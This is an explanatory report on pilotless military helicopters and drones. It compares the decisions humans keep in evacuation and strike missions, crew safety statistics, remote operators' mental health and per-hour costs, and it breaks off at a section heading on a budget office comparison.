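# Unmanned Military and Medical Aircraft: Crew Safety, Cost and the Ethics of Taking People Out of the Loop

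## Unmanned aircraft in combat and rescue, and the decisions people make in a mission

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, has no pilot on board. Armed forces have used drones for years for surveillance and strikes, and some now want pilotless helicopters to carry supplies in and, eventually, wounded soldiers out. They argue that this would keep crews out of danger and save money. Critics respond that unmanned aircraft take doctors and pilots out of life-and-death decisions, make force easier to use and alienate people on the ground.

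Taking people out of the aircraft and taking them out of the decision can happen separately, but the dispute often treats them as one change. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary and a fairly careful look at who decides what during a mission.

### Who flies the aircraft

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft flies it from the ground through a data link. The standard example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone. Its pilot sits in a ground station, sometimes on another continent, beside a sensor operator who works the cameras and the targeting laser.

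An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot in the cockpit. The US Army's H-60Mx is a Black Hawk, the Army's main transport helicopter, which the manufacturer Sikorsky fitted with electronic flight controls, extra sensors and a computer able to fly it. It can go up with the usual two pilots and a crew chief, with a smaller crew or with nobody, according to FlightGlobal's *Sikorsky delivers first autonomous-capable H-60Mx Black Hawk to US Army*. (The Army calls it "optimally piloted", which means the same thing and sounds better.)

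An autonomous aircraft carries out a task, such as navigating, landing or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. For example, the trade magazine AIN (2026) reported in March that Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, had won a US Navy contract for a system that lets supply drones find their way between ships and shore when GPS and communications fail. The company expected to deliver the system in September 2026 and demonstrate it on a small drone.

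These categories overlap because an aircraft can do some tasks autonomously and depend on people for others. A Reaper is remotely piloted, but it flies a preset route by itself if it loses its data link. An H-60Mx with an empty cockpit may still have a crew supervising it from a ground station, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). The person in charge doesn't have to be a pilot. Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which a National Guard soldier used a touchscreen tablet to operate Sikorsky's earlier demonstrator, which carried a 2,900-pound water trailer slung underneath.

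Debates about autonomy usually concern the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action, and a person on the loop can watch and stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves the action or supervises it. These labels fit single decisions better than whole aircraft. On one flight, software might pick the route unchecked, land while an operator watches and can abort, and hold fire until an officer approves. Being on the loop depends on a working link and enough time to react. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor is out of the loop, even if the system is officially classed as on-the-loop.

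### MEDEVAC and CASEVAC

The U.S. Army's manual on medical support, *FM 4-02* (2020), defines two ways of moving the wounded, and the difference between them is important when an aircraft has no crew. Medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) moves patients in dedicated, marked medical vehicles or aircraft, with medical staff who treat them on the way. Casualty evacuation (CASEVAC) moves them in nonmedical vehicles or aircraft, without treatment on the way.

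CASEVAC can mean a cargo helicopter that medics have equipped almost like an ambulance, or soldiers laying a wounded colleague on the floor of whatever is leaving. The U.S. Army manual has a boxed warning that casualties who travel this way may not get proper care or may end up at the wrong hospital, which can lead to disability or death. Commanders should accept the most basic form only when leaving the casualty in place is riskier.

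However, the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) tells medics in the Army's Ranger regiment to plan on CASEVAC as much as possible, because the vehicles are often the nearest available and are usually armed, which helps if fighting continues.

A pilotless helicopter with only a patient in the cabin therefore does the most basic form of CASEVAC, with no one to care for the patient in flight. But the Army's definition of MEDEVAC does not require a pilot on board, so a dedicated, marked helicopter that flew itself with a medic in the cabin would still qualify. It would keep pilots out of danger but still expose the medic.

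### Who decides what

Controllers in an operations centre receive MEDEVAC requests and launch or divert aircraft in order of priority, according to the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook*. CASEVAC arrangements vary, so the handbook tells medics to settle beforehand who has the authority to launch the aircraft. The pilot normally has a say too, especially in bad weather, and some units have left that decision to the pilot in command. A crewed launch can therefore be refused by someone on the ground or by the pilot, who would be aboard.

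The pilots then choose a route and a place to land. Troops on the ground guide the crew in by radio and with coloured smoke, infrared strobes and hand signals, according to FlightGlobal's coverage of Near Earth's Black Hawk conversion. This makes landing hard to automate, because software that can hover well may still be unable to interpret a signal such as purple smoke. Lyle Chamberlain, Near Earth's chief technology officer, told the magazine that autonomy "has to take on the full role of the crew", including work that people take for granted.

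The next step is triage, deciding in what order and with what resources the wounded travel. The medic at the pick-up point does most of this, in consultation with the flight medic if there is one. Once the aircraft is airborne, authority is divided. The U.S. Air Force's *En Route Care Capability* (2019) makes the physician on a critical care team responsible for clinical decisions, under a medical crew director who runs the mission and an aircraft commander who runs the flight. If a patient starts to bleed again, the physician may want a nearer hospital, and the aircraft commander has to judge whether the aircraft can get there. On a crewed flight, they can settle any disagreement in person.

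In a strike, people identify the target, judge whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable, and fire the weapon, which they may still be able to abort until it lands. In a planned strike, a commander usually weighs civilian harm beforehand with a legal adviser. The aircrew then have to notice if civilians have arrived since, for example in a school bus.

Armed forces differ in the details, but they usually divide the work as follows. The last column is based more on designs than on practice.

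| Decision | Crewed aircraft | Remotely piloted aircraft | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: launch | Controller; the pilot can refuse | Controller; the remote pilot can refuse | Controller, or a soldier with a tablet |
| Rescue: route | Pilots | Remote pilot | Software, from a destination that a person enters |
| Rescue: landing | Pilots, with signals from troops on the ground | Remote pilot, through cameras | Software, from sensor readings; an operator may be able to call it off |
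| Rescue: whom to load | Medic on the ground, with the flight medic | Medic or soldiers on the ground | Medic or soldiers on the ground |
| Rescue: treatment in flight | Medic, nurse or doctor on board | A medic, if one flies along; otherwise at most a doctor advising from afar | A medic, if one flies along; otherwise at most a doctor advising from afar |
| Rescue: diversion | Controller, or the pilot in an emergency | Controller or remote pilot | Controller while the link holds; after that, software following preset rules |
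| Strike: identify the target | Aircrew, often with a controller on the ground | Remote pilot, sensor operator and analysts watching video | Software, with or without a person to confirm |
| Strike: judge harm to civilians | Commander and legal adviser beforehand; aircrew at the last moment | Commander and legal adviser beforehand; remote crew at the last moment | Commander before launch, by choosing the area, time and kind of target |
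| Strike: fire | Pilot or weapons officer | Remote pilot | A person, if one must approve; otherwise software |
| Strike: abort | Aircrew, ground controller or commander | Remote crew, ground controller or commander | A supervisor while the link holds; otherwise only software |

Remote piloting removes nobody from these decisions except possibly the flight medic, and it may even add people. A crewed helicopter ambulance might carry two pilots, a crew chief and a medic. A remote rescue could need a pilot and a sensor operator in one ground station, another pair near the landing site, and a doctor on a video link. Both kinds of rescue also need a controller and a ground medic. Nobody has published a standard crew list for a remote rescue, so this count is illustrative, but test flights already suggest that remote missions may use several ground teams. In October 2026 Airbus's American arm and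 its partners showed that they could control a pilotless UH-72, a light military helicopter, from separate sites, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026).

Having pilots on board does not guarantee that a person makes the key decision. In a 2026 US Army exercise, the crew of a piloted Black Hawk launched an Altius-700, a small drone that found its target autonomously, passed on the data and struck (Cenciotti, 2026, *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700*). Whether a person must approve such a strike is a separate question that depends on how the force sets up the weapon, and governments are still arguing over the rules.

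People tend to make decisions earlier when aircraft are autonomous. A commander who approves an area and a type of target in the morning is deciding about whoever is there in the afternoon. In rescue missions, a pilot can look at the weather or the landing site and refuse to go on. Without a pilot, that veto disappears unless another person has it. A soldier with a tablet and a wounded friend beside him is badly placed to hold it, because he has every reason to call the helicopter in and little training in judging whether it can land.

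### What is in service and what is in test

Remotely piloted strike aircraft such as the Reaper have been in service since the 2000s, but crewed helicopters still fly regular MEDEVAC missions. No pilotless Black Hawk had entered regular service by early December 2026, though three programmes are trying to produce one.

The Army already has the H-60Mx, which it received in March 2026 and plans to use as a flying laboratory. The aircraft came out of ALIAS, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started more than a decade ago to build a removable autonomy kit for existing aircraft. ALIAS produced Sikorsky's MATRIX software, which flew an older Black Hawk with nobody aboard in 2022. That flight ran from pre-flight checks to landing and included simulated system failures, according to DARPA (2026).

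Its testers are still working on fairly basic matters. Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75* reported that Brigadier General David Phillips told reporters in April that they wanted to develop the connections between the autonomy software and the flight controls and to find the best sensors. (The MV-75 is a tiltrotor that the Army plans to field from 2030.) Sikorsky is to build three more Black Hawks with MATRIX to collect soldiers' feedback, according to Defense Daily's *Sikorsky Developing 'Black Hawk Next' As A Follow-On to UH-60M*. In the longer term, the U.S. Army wants a kit that would fit its whole fleet of hundreds of Black Hawks. The Army, which is the customer, described the system as "robust and reliable" at the handover, but no test results had surfaced publicly by early December to support that description.

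Sikorsky's U-Hawk goes further than an optionally piloted helicopter because it has no cockpit. *S-70UAS U-Hawk Fully Autonomous Helicopter*, a product page from Sikorsky's parent company, Lockheed Martin, advertises 25% more cargo space and says an operator can give the aircraft destinations and goals "through a few taps on a tablet". Sikorsky converted an old Black Hawk in ten months and showed it in October 2025. Company officials had expected flight tests by mid-2026, but on 12 October the prototype had not flown and had no publicly announced contract, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program*. Days later, Sikorsky's head, Rich Benton, said the aircraft had formally entered a test programme and the Marines were "leaning forward", as Defense Daily's *Sikorsky's Unmanned U-Hawk Enters Flight Test Program, Sees 'More Interest' From Marines*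 reported. Sikorsky promised a first flight before the end of the year, but no report of one had appeared by early December.

Near Earth Autonomy's RUC-60 is a UH-60L Black Hawk, a model the Army is retiring, converted to fly with or without a pilot. The Army put $15 million into the work under a deal announced in April 2025, FlightGlobal reported, and a fully automated flight, including take-off and landing, followed that summer. In the latest tests, on 19 November 2026 at Tullahoma, Tennessee, operators on the ground sent the helicopter commands to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away. Ryan (2026) reported in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* that it followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. More flights will follow in 2027.

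The RUC-60 is also the clearest example of a design that would take people out of the loop for long stretches. Its makers want it to work without GPS, a remote pilot or a continuous data link, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell Advance Unmanned Black Hawk for Contested Logistics*. In the November tests, however, operators redirected the aircraft in flight.

Europe is a little behind. Airbus first flew its U145, a pilotless version of the H145 light helicopter, in November 2026, with a pilot and a test engineer on board. Their presence lets the company test the technology without meeting the stricter rules for purely unmanned aircraft, and Airbus expects the U145 to enter service at the start of the next decade, according to AIN's *Airbus Starts Flight Campaign With Autonomous H145 Helicopter* (2026). For combat, the drone maker General Atomics and the US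 Air Force used an MQ-20 jet in February 2026 to test autonomous mission flying for a future class of drones, as GA-ASI (2026) announced.

All these helicopters are primarily cargo aircraft. Carrying the wounded on unmanned aircraft is still mostly a proposal, although Ukrainian units have already used drones in rescues. FlightGlobal lists casualty evacuation under fire among the possible uses of the H-60Mx. Near Earth's chief executive, Sanjiv Singh, includes it with disaster relief among the new missions that could follow once the supply version works.

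## How much danger crews are spared, and where the danger goes

An empty cockpit spares a crew whatever danger the flight would have held, and that danger varies enormously. Multiplying four quantities gives an estimate of it:

*Expected crew deaths = missions × chance of losing the aircraft on a mission × people aboard × share of them killed in a loss*

Suppose a helicopter with four crew flies two-hour missions, and half the people aboard die when it goes down. At five losses per 100,000 flight hours, the chance of losing it on any one mission is 1 in 10,000. Each loss kills two people, so on average one crew member dies for every 5,000 missions. Now suppose the enemy has good air defences and the helicopter goes down on 5% of missions. A unit that flew 100 of these missions would expect to lose five helicopters and ten people, or one crew member for every ten missions.

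The danger to crews also depends on who stays aboard. If the helicopter flew itself but kept a medic in the cabin, one medic would still die for every 40 missions at the 5% rate.

### Helicopter losses in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

Air ambulance work was some of the most dangerous flying of the Vietnam War. The enemy brought down US Army air ambulances at 1.5 times the rate of nonmedical helicopters on combat missions. The ratio was 3.3 when compared with all other helicopter missions, but that overstates the danger because those missions included plenty of routine flying away from the fighting.

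About 1,400 Army officers flew the ambulances, and slightly more than a third were killed or injured. That figure excludes the crew chiefs and medics beside them, who suffered similarly. Enemy fire killed about 40 of the pilots and wounded or injured another 180. Crashes unrelated to the enemy, many of them at night or in bad weather, killed slightly more pilots, 48, and injured about 200.

The ambulances moved 850,000 to 900,000 patients at about two per mission, which implies roughly 440,000 missions and about one pilot death for every 5,000. If crew chiefs and medics died at the same rate as pilots, about one crew member died for every 2,500 missions. The missions were short, averaging about fifty minutes in the peak years.

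The best source for Iraq and Afghanistan is a study that Congress ordered, *Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability*. Couch and Lindell (2010) counted 375 American military helicopter losses and 496 deaths worldwide between October 2001 and September 2009. Their losses include any accident that killed or permanently disabled someone or did more than $1 million of damage.

In the study, the accident rate inside the war zones was 5.19 per 100,000 flight hours, more than twice the rate of losses to enemy fire there, 2.31. People often compare the enemy-fire rate with the study's overall accident rate of 2.71, which is only slightly higher, but the overall rate covers flying all over the world, including training at home.

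In the study's detailed figures, human factors accounted for 78% of losses and 84% of deaths in accidents, which is more precise than the claim that they accounted for more than 79% of losses and deaths. When shootdowns are included, human-factor accidents made up a little under two-thirds of all losses. Typically, the pilot flew into the ground, hit a wire or lost sight of the landing site in a cloud of dust.

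The study also partly supports the assumption that half the crew die. Attack and observation helicopters normally carry two people, and 35 losses to enemy fire killed 33, or nearly half of those aboard. Helicopters that carry passengers lost far more, 3.2 people per shootdown, and most of the dead overall were passengers. When the Taliban shot down a Chinook transport helicopter in Afghanistan in August 2011, 38 people died, no more than eight of them crew, according to figures in Long War Journal's *Iran downs US fighter jet, 1 crew member recovered* (2026). Without a crew aboard, the shootdown would still have killed at least 30 people.

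Peacetime flying is much safer. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025) reported that the Army averaged 0.84 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Class A, the most serious category, covers deaths, permanent total disability, destroyed aircraft and very expensive damage. The Associated Press's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reported that the rate of severe accidents across the US military was 55% higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier.

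Putting these rates into the illustrative helicopter, with its four crew and two-hour missions, gives the following.

| Conditions | Losses | Missions per crew death |
|---|---|---|
| US Army flying, 2019–23, accidents | 0.84 per 100,000 hours | About 30,000 |
| Iraq and Afghanistan, accidents only | 5.19 per 100,000 hours | About 4,800 |
| Iraq and Afghanistan, accidents and enemy fire | 7.50 per 100,000 hours | About 3,300 |
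| Strong air defences (hypothetical) | 5% of missions | 10 |

The peacetime row probably overstates the danger, since many Class A accidents kill nobody. The bottom row is far outside recent American experience. Even in Vietnam, the enemy hit helicopter ambulances on only one in 44 of the missions where they hovered to winch up patients, and most helicopters survived a hit. In the first five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, enemy fire brought down two crewed American aircraft while US forces flew more than 13,000 missions, according to The Indian Express' *US jets down, one airman missing* (2026).

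A 5% loss rate is still worth planning for, because a war against a well-armed state could produce it near the front. In *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation*, a survey for the US Defense Department, Nichols (2024) expects contested airspace to limit evacuation in such a war and delay care for the wounded. But losses that high would partly weaken the crew-safety argument, because few commanders would keep sending crewed helicopters into an area where one in twenty failed to return. A pilotless helicopter there would mostly fly missions that otherwise would not happen, so it would spare few crews. The wounded would gain from those missions but would also bear the risk of the flight.

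The crew-safety argument for pilotless aircraft is strongest where flying is dangerous but crews go anyway, as they did in Vietnam. In ordinary peacetime transport, a pilotless helicopter would save very few lives, and it might cause some deaths if it crashed more often with passengers aboard.

### Downed crews in the war with Iran

The formula leaves out the people sent to recover a crew after an aircraft is lost. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how much this omission can matter.

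*U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the United States had lost 49 drones in the war by 5 October. Of these, 45 were Reapers, which had no crew aboard to rescue. The report also lists 32 crewed aircraft as lost or damaged. The total of 81 was nearly double the 42 that the same researchers had counted in May (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*).

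*US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) lists what happened to the crew of each lost aircraft up to 4 December. Nine aircraft went down in flight with 22 people aboard. Six people died when a refuelling tanker crashed over Iraq after an incident with another tanker, and one disappeared when a Navy Sea Hawk helicopter came down in the Arabian Sea. Neither aircraft was shot down. Everyone aboard the aircraft that weapons brought down survived, including six airmen whose three F-15E fighters were hit by friendly fire over Kuwait. The cause of the latest loss, an F-16 off Oman, is still in dispute, but its pilot also survived. Fighter crews, unlike most helicopter crews, have ejection seats, so the assumption that half the crew is killed is far too pessimistic for them.

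On 3 April an Iranian missile brought down an F-15E over the Zagros Mountains. Rescuers recovered the pilot within hours, but the weapons officer waited 50 hours with a broken back. His parachute had partly failed, and he had hit the ground at more than 70 miles per hour. The effort to reach the two men put almost 100 American troops on the ground inside Iran, according to *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue* (Slayton, 2026).

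The United States lost seven aircraft in the rescue of the F-15E's crew. Two MC-130J transports got stuck in Iran, and US forces blew them up, along with four Little Bird helicopters, to keep them out of Iranian hands. Enemy fire hit an A-10 attack jet that had joined the search, and its pilot had to eject. A rescue helicopter also came back damaged. President Trump said nobody was killed or wounded in the rescue, according to UNIAN's *США втратили у війні в Ірані вже 7 цінних літаків*, a Ukrainian summary of a CNN analysis. With 100 people on the ground in hostile territory, there could easily have been casualties.

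If a Reaper had gone down in the same place, there would have been no crew to search for. This is probably the largest benefit the simple formula leaves out, and it is greatest where the enemy controls the ground.

Two later rescues suggest that uncrewed rescue vehicles can help as well. In June an uncrewed boat picked up the two crew of an Apache helicopter that went down near the Strait of Hormuz, apparently after an Iranian drone hit it. On 4 December the same type of boat, a Saronic Corsair, recovered the F-16 pilot off Oman. No rescuers had to fly to the survivors in either case. But both rescues were at sea and the survivors were well enough to be taken aboard, so neither shows what an uncrewed vehicle could do for a man with a broken back on a mountain.

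The use of Reapers in place of crewed aircraft spared somewhere between zero and 45 crews in the 45 losses, and nobody can say exactly how many. Air forces send Reapers to places where they would hesitate to send a crewed jet. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the United States still turns to them partly because of safety. The Houthis in Yemen shot down at least 15 between October 2023 and April 2025, according to ABC News' *Houthis shoot down growing number of US drones*. Without drones, commanders would have flown some of those missions with crews, flown others from farther away and dropped the rest.

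### Whether pilot error goes away

Even if human error causes most helicopter accidents, the Reaper's record gives little reason to expect that removing the pilot would prevent most of them.

The Air Force's Reapers averaged 7.2 Class A accidents and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). The service has not updated its public data since. These are annual counts, not rates per flight hour, but they allow a rough comparison with the Army's rate of 0.84 per 100,000 hours. To match that rate with 7.2 accidents a year, the Reapers would have had to fly about 860,000 hours a year. The Air Force had about 280 Reapers in 2025, so each one, including those under repair, would have had to fly more than eight hours every day. The true total was almost certainly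 lower, so Reapers probably had more serious accidents per hour than the Army's aircraft did.

The gap may have narrowed. The magazine counted at least 12 more accidents between October 2022 and August 2025, a slower pace if the count is complete, and the accident rate for crewed aircraft has been rising. A Reaper is also so expensive that nearly any crash counts as Class A, even one into empty sea.

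Some of these accidents would have happened with anyone at the controls. In the crash that prompted the article, a Reaper's propeller came off over the Mediterranean, and no pilot could have flown the aircraft home. The propeller apparently came off because a ring that held part of the assembly had worn out early.

Pilots can still make errors from a ground station. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reported that Predator and Reaper crews surveyed in 2010 named long hours, rotating shifts, the effort of watching screens without a break, and badly designed workstations among their main sources of stress. The researchers thought it reasonable to suppose that distress on that scale raises the risk of human error in drone accidents, though they did not measure the link.

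Couch and Lindell concluded that many helicopter accidents happened to properly trained pilots because something kept them from noticing what was going wrong. Remote pilots are less able to notice than pilots on board, because they see the ground through a camera, with a delay, and cannot feel the aircraft start to sink.

Software might handle the most common causes of helicopter crew deaths better than either kind of pilot. It does not get tired at night, and a laser or radar can measure the ground in conditions in which a person cannot see. Near Earth's November 2026 tests targeted these dangers. Couch and Lindell recommended similar tools in 2010, including terrain warnings, obstacle radar and better flight controls, but for *crewed* helicopters.

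Autonomy could give much of its safety benefit to pilots who stay in the cockpit, and optionally piloted helicopters are one way to do this. Better seats and restraints would also help. Of the 145 people who died in helicopter losses to enemy fire in Couch and Lindell's data, only 12 died from the immediate effects of a weapon. The rest most likely died from the crashes.

Autonomous flight also allows new mistakes. A tired soldier can enter the wrong destination on a tablet, a mechanic can miss a worn part, and a programmer can fail to account for a power line. None of these people are aboard, so no crew die even if the number of accidents stays the same, but any patient in the cabin is still exposed to all of these errors.

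### People who stay near the aircraft

Soldiers still have to find, retrieve and load casualties, which Nichols lists among the unsolved problems of autonomous evacuation. They have to bring the wounded person to the landing site and stay there while a large, noisy aircraft shows the enemy where they are. A crewed ambulance brings a crew chief and a medic who can help with the lifting. If the aircraft arrives without a crew, the soldiers have to do all the loading and secure the patient themselves, so they may spend longer in the open.

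Some of the danger goes to whoever controls the aircraft. The enemy can't easily reach a Reaper pilot in Nevada, but it can attack a soldier flying a drone from a tablet near the front. In Ukraine both armies hunt drone operators because a skilled operator is harder to replace than a drone. They find them by tracing their radio signals or following a drone back to where it came from. If an unmanned evacuation helicopter needs one ground team near the landing site and another at the launch point, the enemy can search for both.

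Long-range drones also need people at bases to arm, fuel, launch and repair them. Of the 32 crewed aircraft on the Congressional Research Service's list for the Iran war, 15 were hit on the ground, at one base in Saudi Arabia and one in Jordan. The strike on the Saudi base, Prince Sultan Air Base, on 27 March injured at least ten American service members, according to UNIAN's summary. *Airmen Under Fire* (Altman, 2026) reports the Air Force chief of staff's accounts of airmen who kept working through Iranian barrages. Replacing every crewed aircraft at those bases with a drone would have removed the pilots, but mechanics would still have been in danger.

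The remaining risk depends partly on how far from danger an aircraft can be based and how many people it needs there. Controlling it from another continent does not by itself protect the crew that launches it.

An uncrewed Black Hawk, which weighs about five tonnes empty, can still kill people on the ground if it crashes. A pilot aboard may be able to steer a failing aircraft away from a road or a school. With nobody aboard, that depends on a working data link or on software that can recognise a bad place to crash. The extra danger is small over desert or sea and larger over a town. Where it exists, some of the risk has moved from crews to civilians, which raises a moral objection as well as a practical one.

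### Psychological harm to remote crews

Remote crews are physically safe, but their work can involve watching people die. Operators may follow a person on video for a long time before a strike and then survey the damage. Some become attached to the people they track, and some grieve for soldiers they were trying to protect or for civilians they helped kill.

The Air Force has surveyed these crews several times, and the results depend a good deal on how cases are counted. In the 2010 survey of 670 Predator and Reaper operators, about 20% reported high distress. About 5% scored at least 50 on a standard checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which indicates a high risk of the disorder. The figure was 2% for noncombat airmen at the same bases and an estimated 12% to 17% for soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan.

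In 2012, Chappelle and colleagues repeated the survey online and received 1,094 replies. High distress had fallen to 10.72%, and only 1.57% reached the PTSD cut-off. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), apparently based on the same survey with slightly fewer respondents, reported a PTSD figure of 4.3%. It counted everyone who reported the pattern of moderate or severe symptoms that the diagnosis requires, whatever their total score. About half of the crews did not reply. The survey was anonymous, but the invitation came from their commanders, and people with the worst symptoms may have been more or less inclined to answer.

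A later study, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), included only operators who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these 715 operators, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. According to a summary in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), the risk was greater for operators who worked more than 50 hours a week, had seen more bystanders killed, or felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

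These rates are well below those of soldiers returning from ground combat. But remote crews fare somewhat worse than pilots of crewed aircraft, who are the better comparison when deciding whether to replace crewed aircraft. Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2019 show that, after adjusting for age, deployments and other differences, remote pilots had mental health or behavioural diagnoses at 44% of the rate in other Air Force jobs. The figure for pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed was 31%. Both figures are probably too low, because a diagnosis can ground pilots for months, which gives them a good reason to avoid the doctor.

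The rest of the remote crew, mainly sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, had about the same overall rate as other airmen but a 32% higher rate of PTSD. Many discussions of "drone pilots" miss that these crew members seem to be harmed more than the pilots.

A 2023 literature review also found that remote crews in general show more psychiatric symptoms than crews of crewed aircraft, Army Times (2026) reported. Congress has now ordered the Pentagon to study the question. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the study will cover depression, anxiety, burnout and PTSD, as well as moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes to be wrong. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (2026) are already working on a model of moral injury in which watching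 combat remotely contributes to it and support from other people reduces it.

These harms are far smaller than the benefit where crews would otherwise die every few dozen missions. Where the formula predicts one death in several thousand missions, the gap is smaller, particularly if remote operations need more people than crewed ones. But part of the harm has little to do with remote control. In the 2012 survey, operators complained mainly about too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours, all of which the Air Force could improve without changing the aircraft.

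## What a mission costs with and without a crew

Drones have a reputation for being cheap, usually based on their cost per flight hour. The Pentagon publishes hourly rates for most of its aircraft, which it uses to bill anyone who borrows one. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the Air Force charged other parts of the military $830 an hour for a Reaper drone and $14,818 for an F-16 fighter, about 18 times as much, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates*. *Reaching Farther, Risking Less*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists lower purchase prices and hourly costs among the advantages of remotely crewed systems.

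Some of the saving is real, but hourly rates are a bad way to measure it.

### Why cost per flight hour misleads

The rates below, from the same price list, are what other federal agencies pay. They include crew pay as well as operation and maintenance (mainly fuel, parts and repairs).

| Aircraft | Operation and maintenance | Crew pay | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9A Reaper, Air Force | $830 | $182 | $1,012 |
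| MQ-9A Reaper, Navy list | $6,575 | $294 | $6,869 |
| F-16C fighter, Air Force | $14,818 | $120 | $14,938 |
| F-16C fighter, Navy | $5,993 | $114 | $6,107 |
| UH-60M Black Hawk, Army | $4,094 | $270 | $4,364 |
| UH-60L Black Hawk (older), Army | $8,161 | $270 | $8,431 |
| HH-60W rescue helicopter, Air Force | $12,738 | $364 | $13,102 |

The Reaper on the Navy's list, which includes Marine Corps aircraft, costs eight times as much per hour as the same model in the Air Force. The Navy's single-seat F-16C costs $5,993 an hour and its two-seat F-16D costs $57,755, a gap too large for a second seat to explain. These differences probably arise because each rate is roughly a year's spending divided by a year's flying hours, so a few aircraft that need a big repair or sit on the ground for months can change the rate greatly.

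The rates can also change sharply from year to year. The Navy's Triton, a large surveillance drone, cost $26,575 an hour in the Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Reimbursable Rates* and $11,028 two years later. The Navy's P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft, cost less in both years, at $7,486 and $8,609. Among smaller aircraft, the Department of Defense's *FY 2023 Reimbursable Rates* lists the RQ-21A, a drone launched from a catapult, at $11,521 an hour and the crewed UC-12W, a twin-propeller transport, at $2,544. The choice of aircraft can therefore make drones look cheap, as with the Air Force's Reaper, or expensive, as with the RQ-21A.

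The table's $270 an hour in crew pay for a Black Hawk seems to cover four people at a little under $70 each. Removing all four from a UH-60M would therefore save about 6% of its hourly rate, and keeping the medic would reduce the saving. The model of helicopter makes a bigger difference. Near Earth Autonomy's pilotless RUC-60 is a converted UH-60L, which costs $8,161 an hour before crew pay, nearly twice the rate of a newer UH-60M with its full crew.

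The hourly rates also leave out nearly all of the purchase price. Private users pay an extra charge for wear on the aircraft, but for the Air Force's Reaper it is $40 an hour. At that rate, a $30 million Reaper would have to fly for 750,000 hours, or about 85 years nonstop, to cover its price. The list has no charge for the risk that the aircraft will be shot down.

Finally, hourly costs are not directly comparable because aircraft do different work in an hour. A Reaper can watch a road for more than 20 hours. An F-16 would need aerial refuelling to do the same, and the standard tanker, the KC-135, costs about $21,000 an hour, more than the fighter, though one tanker can serve several fighters. But an F-16 covers much more ground in an hour, and a Reaper can't do many of a fighter's jobs.

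### Building the full cost

A fairer sum for one mission looks like this:

*Mission cost = hours × (fuel and maintenance + crew + ground staff and links + purchase price ÷ lifetime hours) + chance of loss × replacement price*

Crew costs have to include training, which costs far more than pay. Pilots of crewed aircraft must fly regularly to stay competent, and the hourly rate counts those practice hours the same as mission hours. If half of a helicopter's flying is practice, each mission hour means paying for two hours of fuel and maintenance. Remote crews can do much more of their practice in a simulator, an advantage for drones that the official rates don't reflect.

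Ground staff add to the cost of flying a drone. In 2011 American newspapers reported an Air Force figure of at least 168 people to keep one Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours. These included mechanics, launch crews and the analysts who watched the video. An F-16 mission needed fewer than 100 people but lasted only a few hours, so keeping a fighter overhead all day would take more people than the drone does. The Air Force may need fewer people for its drones now.

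In fiscal 2027 the average enlisted American will receive just over $90,000, counting housing and food allowances, and the average officer about $155,400, according to the White House (2026). If all 168 people earned the enlisted average, a round-the-clock patrol would cost about $15 million a year in pay, or $1,700 per hour in the air. The official rate for the Air Force's Reaper includes $182 an hour for pay, about enough for only one pilot and one sensor operator. Some of the other staff may be contractors whose cost appears elsewhere, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The price list also has no separate line for satellite links.

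CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* is more cautious than the think tank's other brief, concluding that remotely crewed systems do not directly lower costs if armed forces staff and operate them as they do crewed ones. The rescue missions in the first section could easily have the same problem, since they use a ground team at each end and a doctor on a video link.

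The last two terms of the formula overlap a little. An aircraft lost halfway through its life has already done half the flying its owner paid for, so adding the full replacement price counts some money twice. The error is small when losses are rare, and it matters little when they are so common that the loss term is much larger than the others. Between these extremes, analysts can drop the loss term and instead divide the purchase price by the hours an aircraft is likely to fly before it retires or crashes.

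### The Congressional Budget Office's comparison

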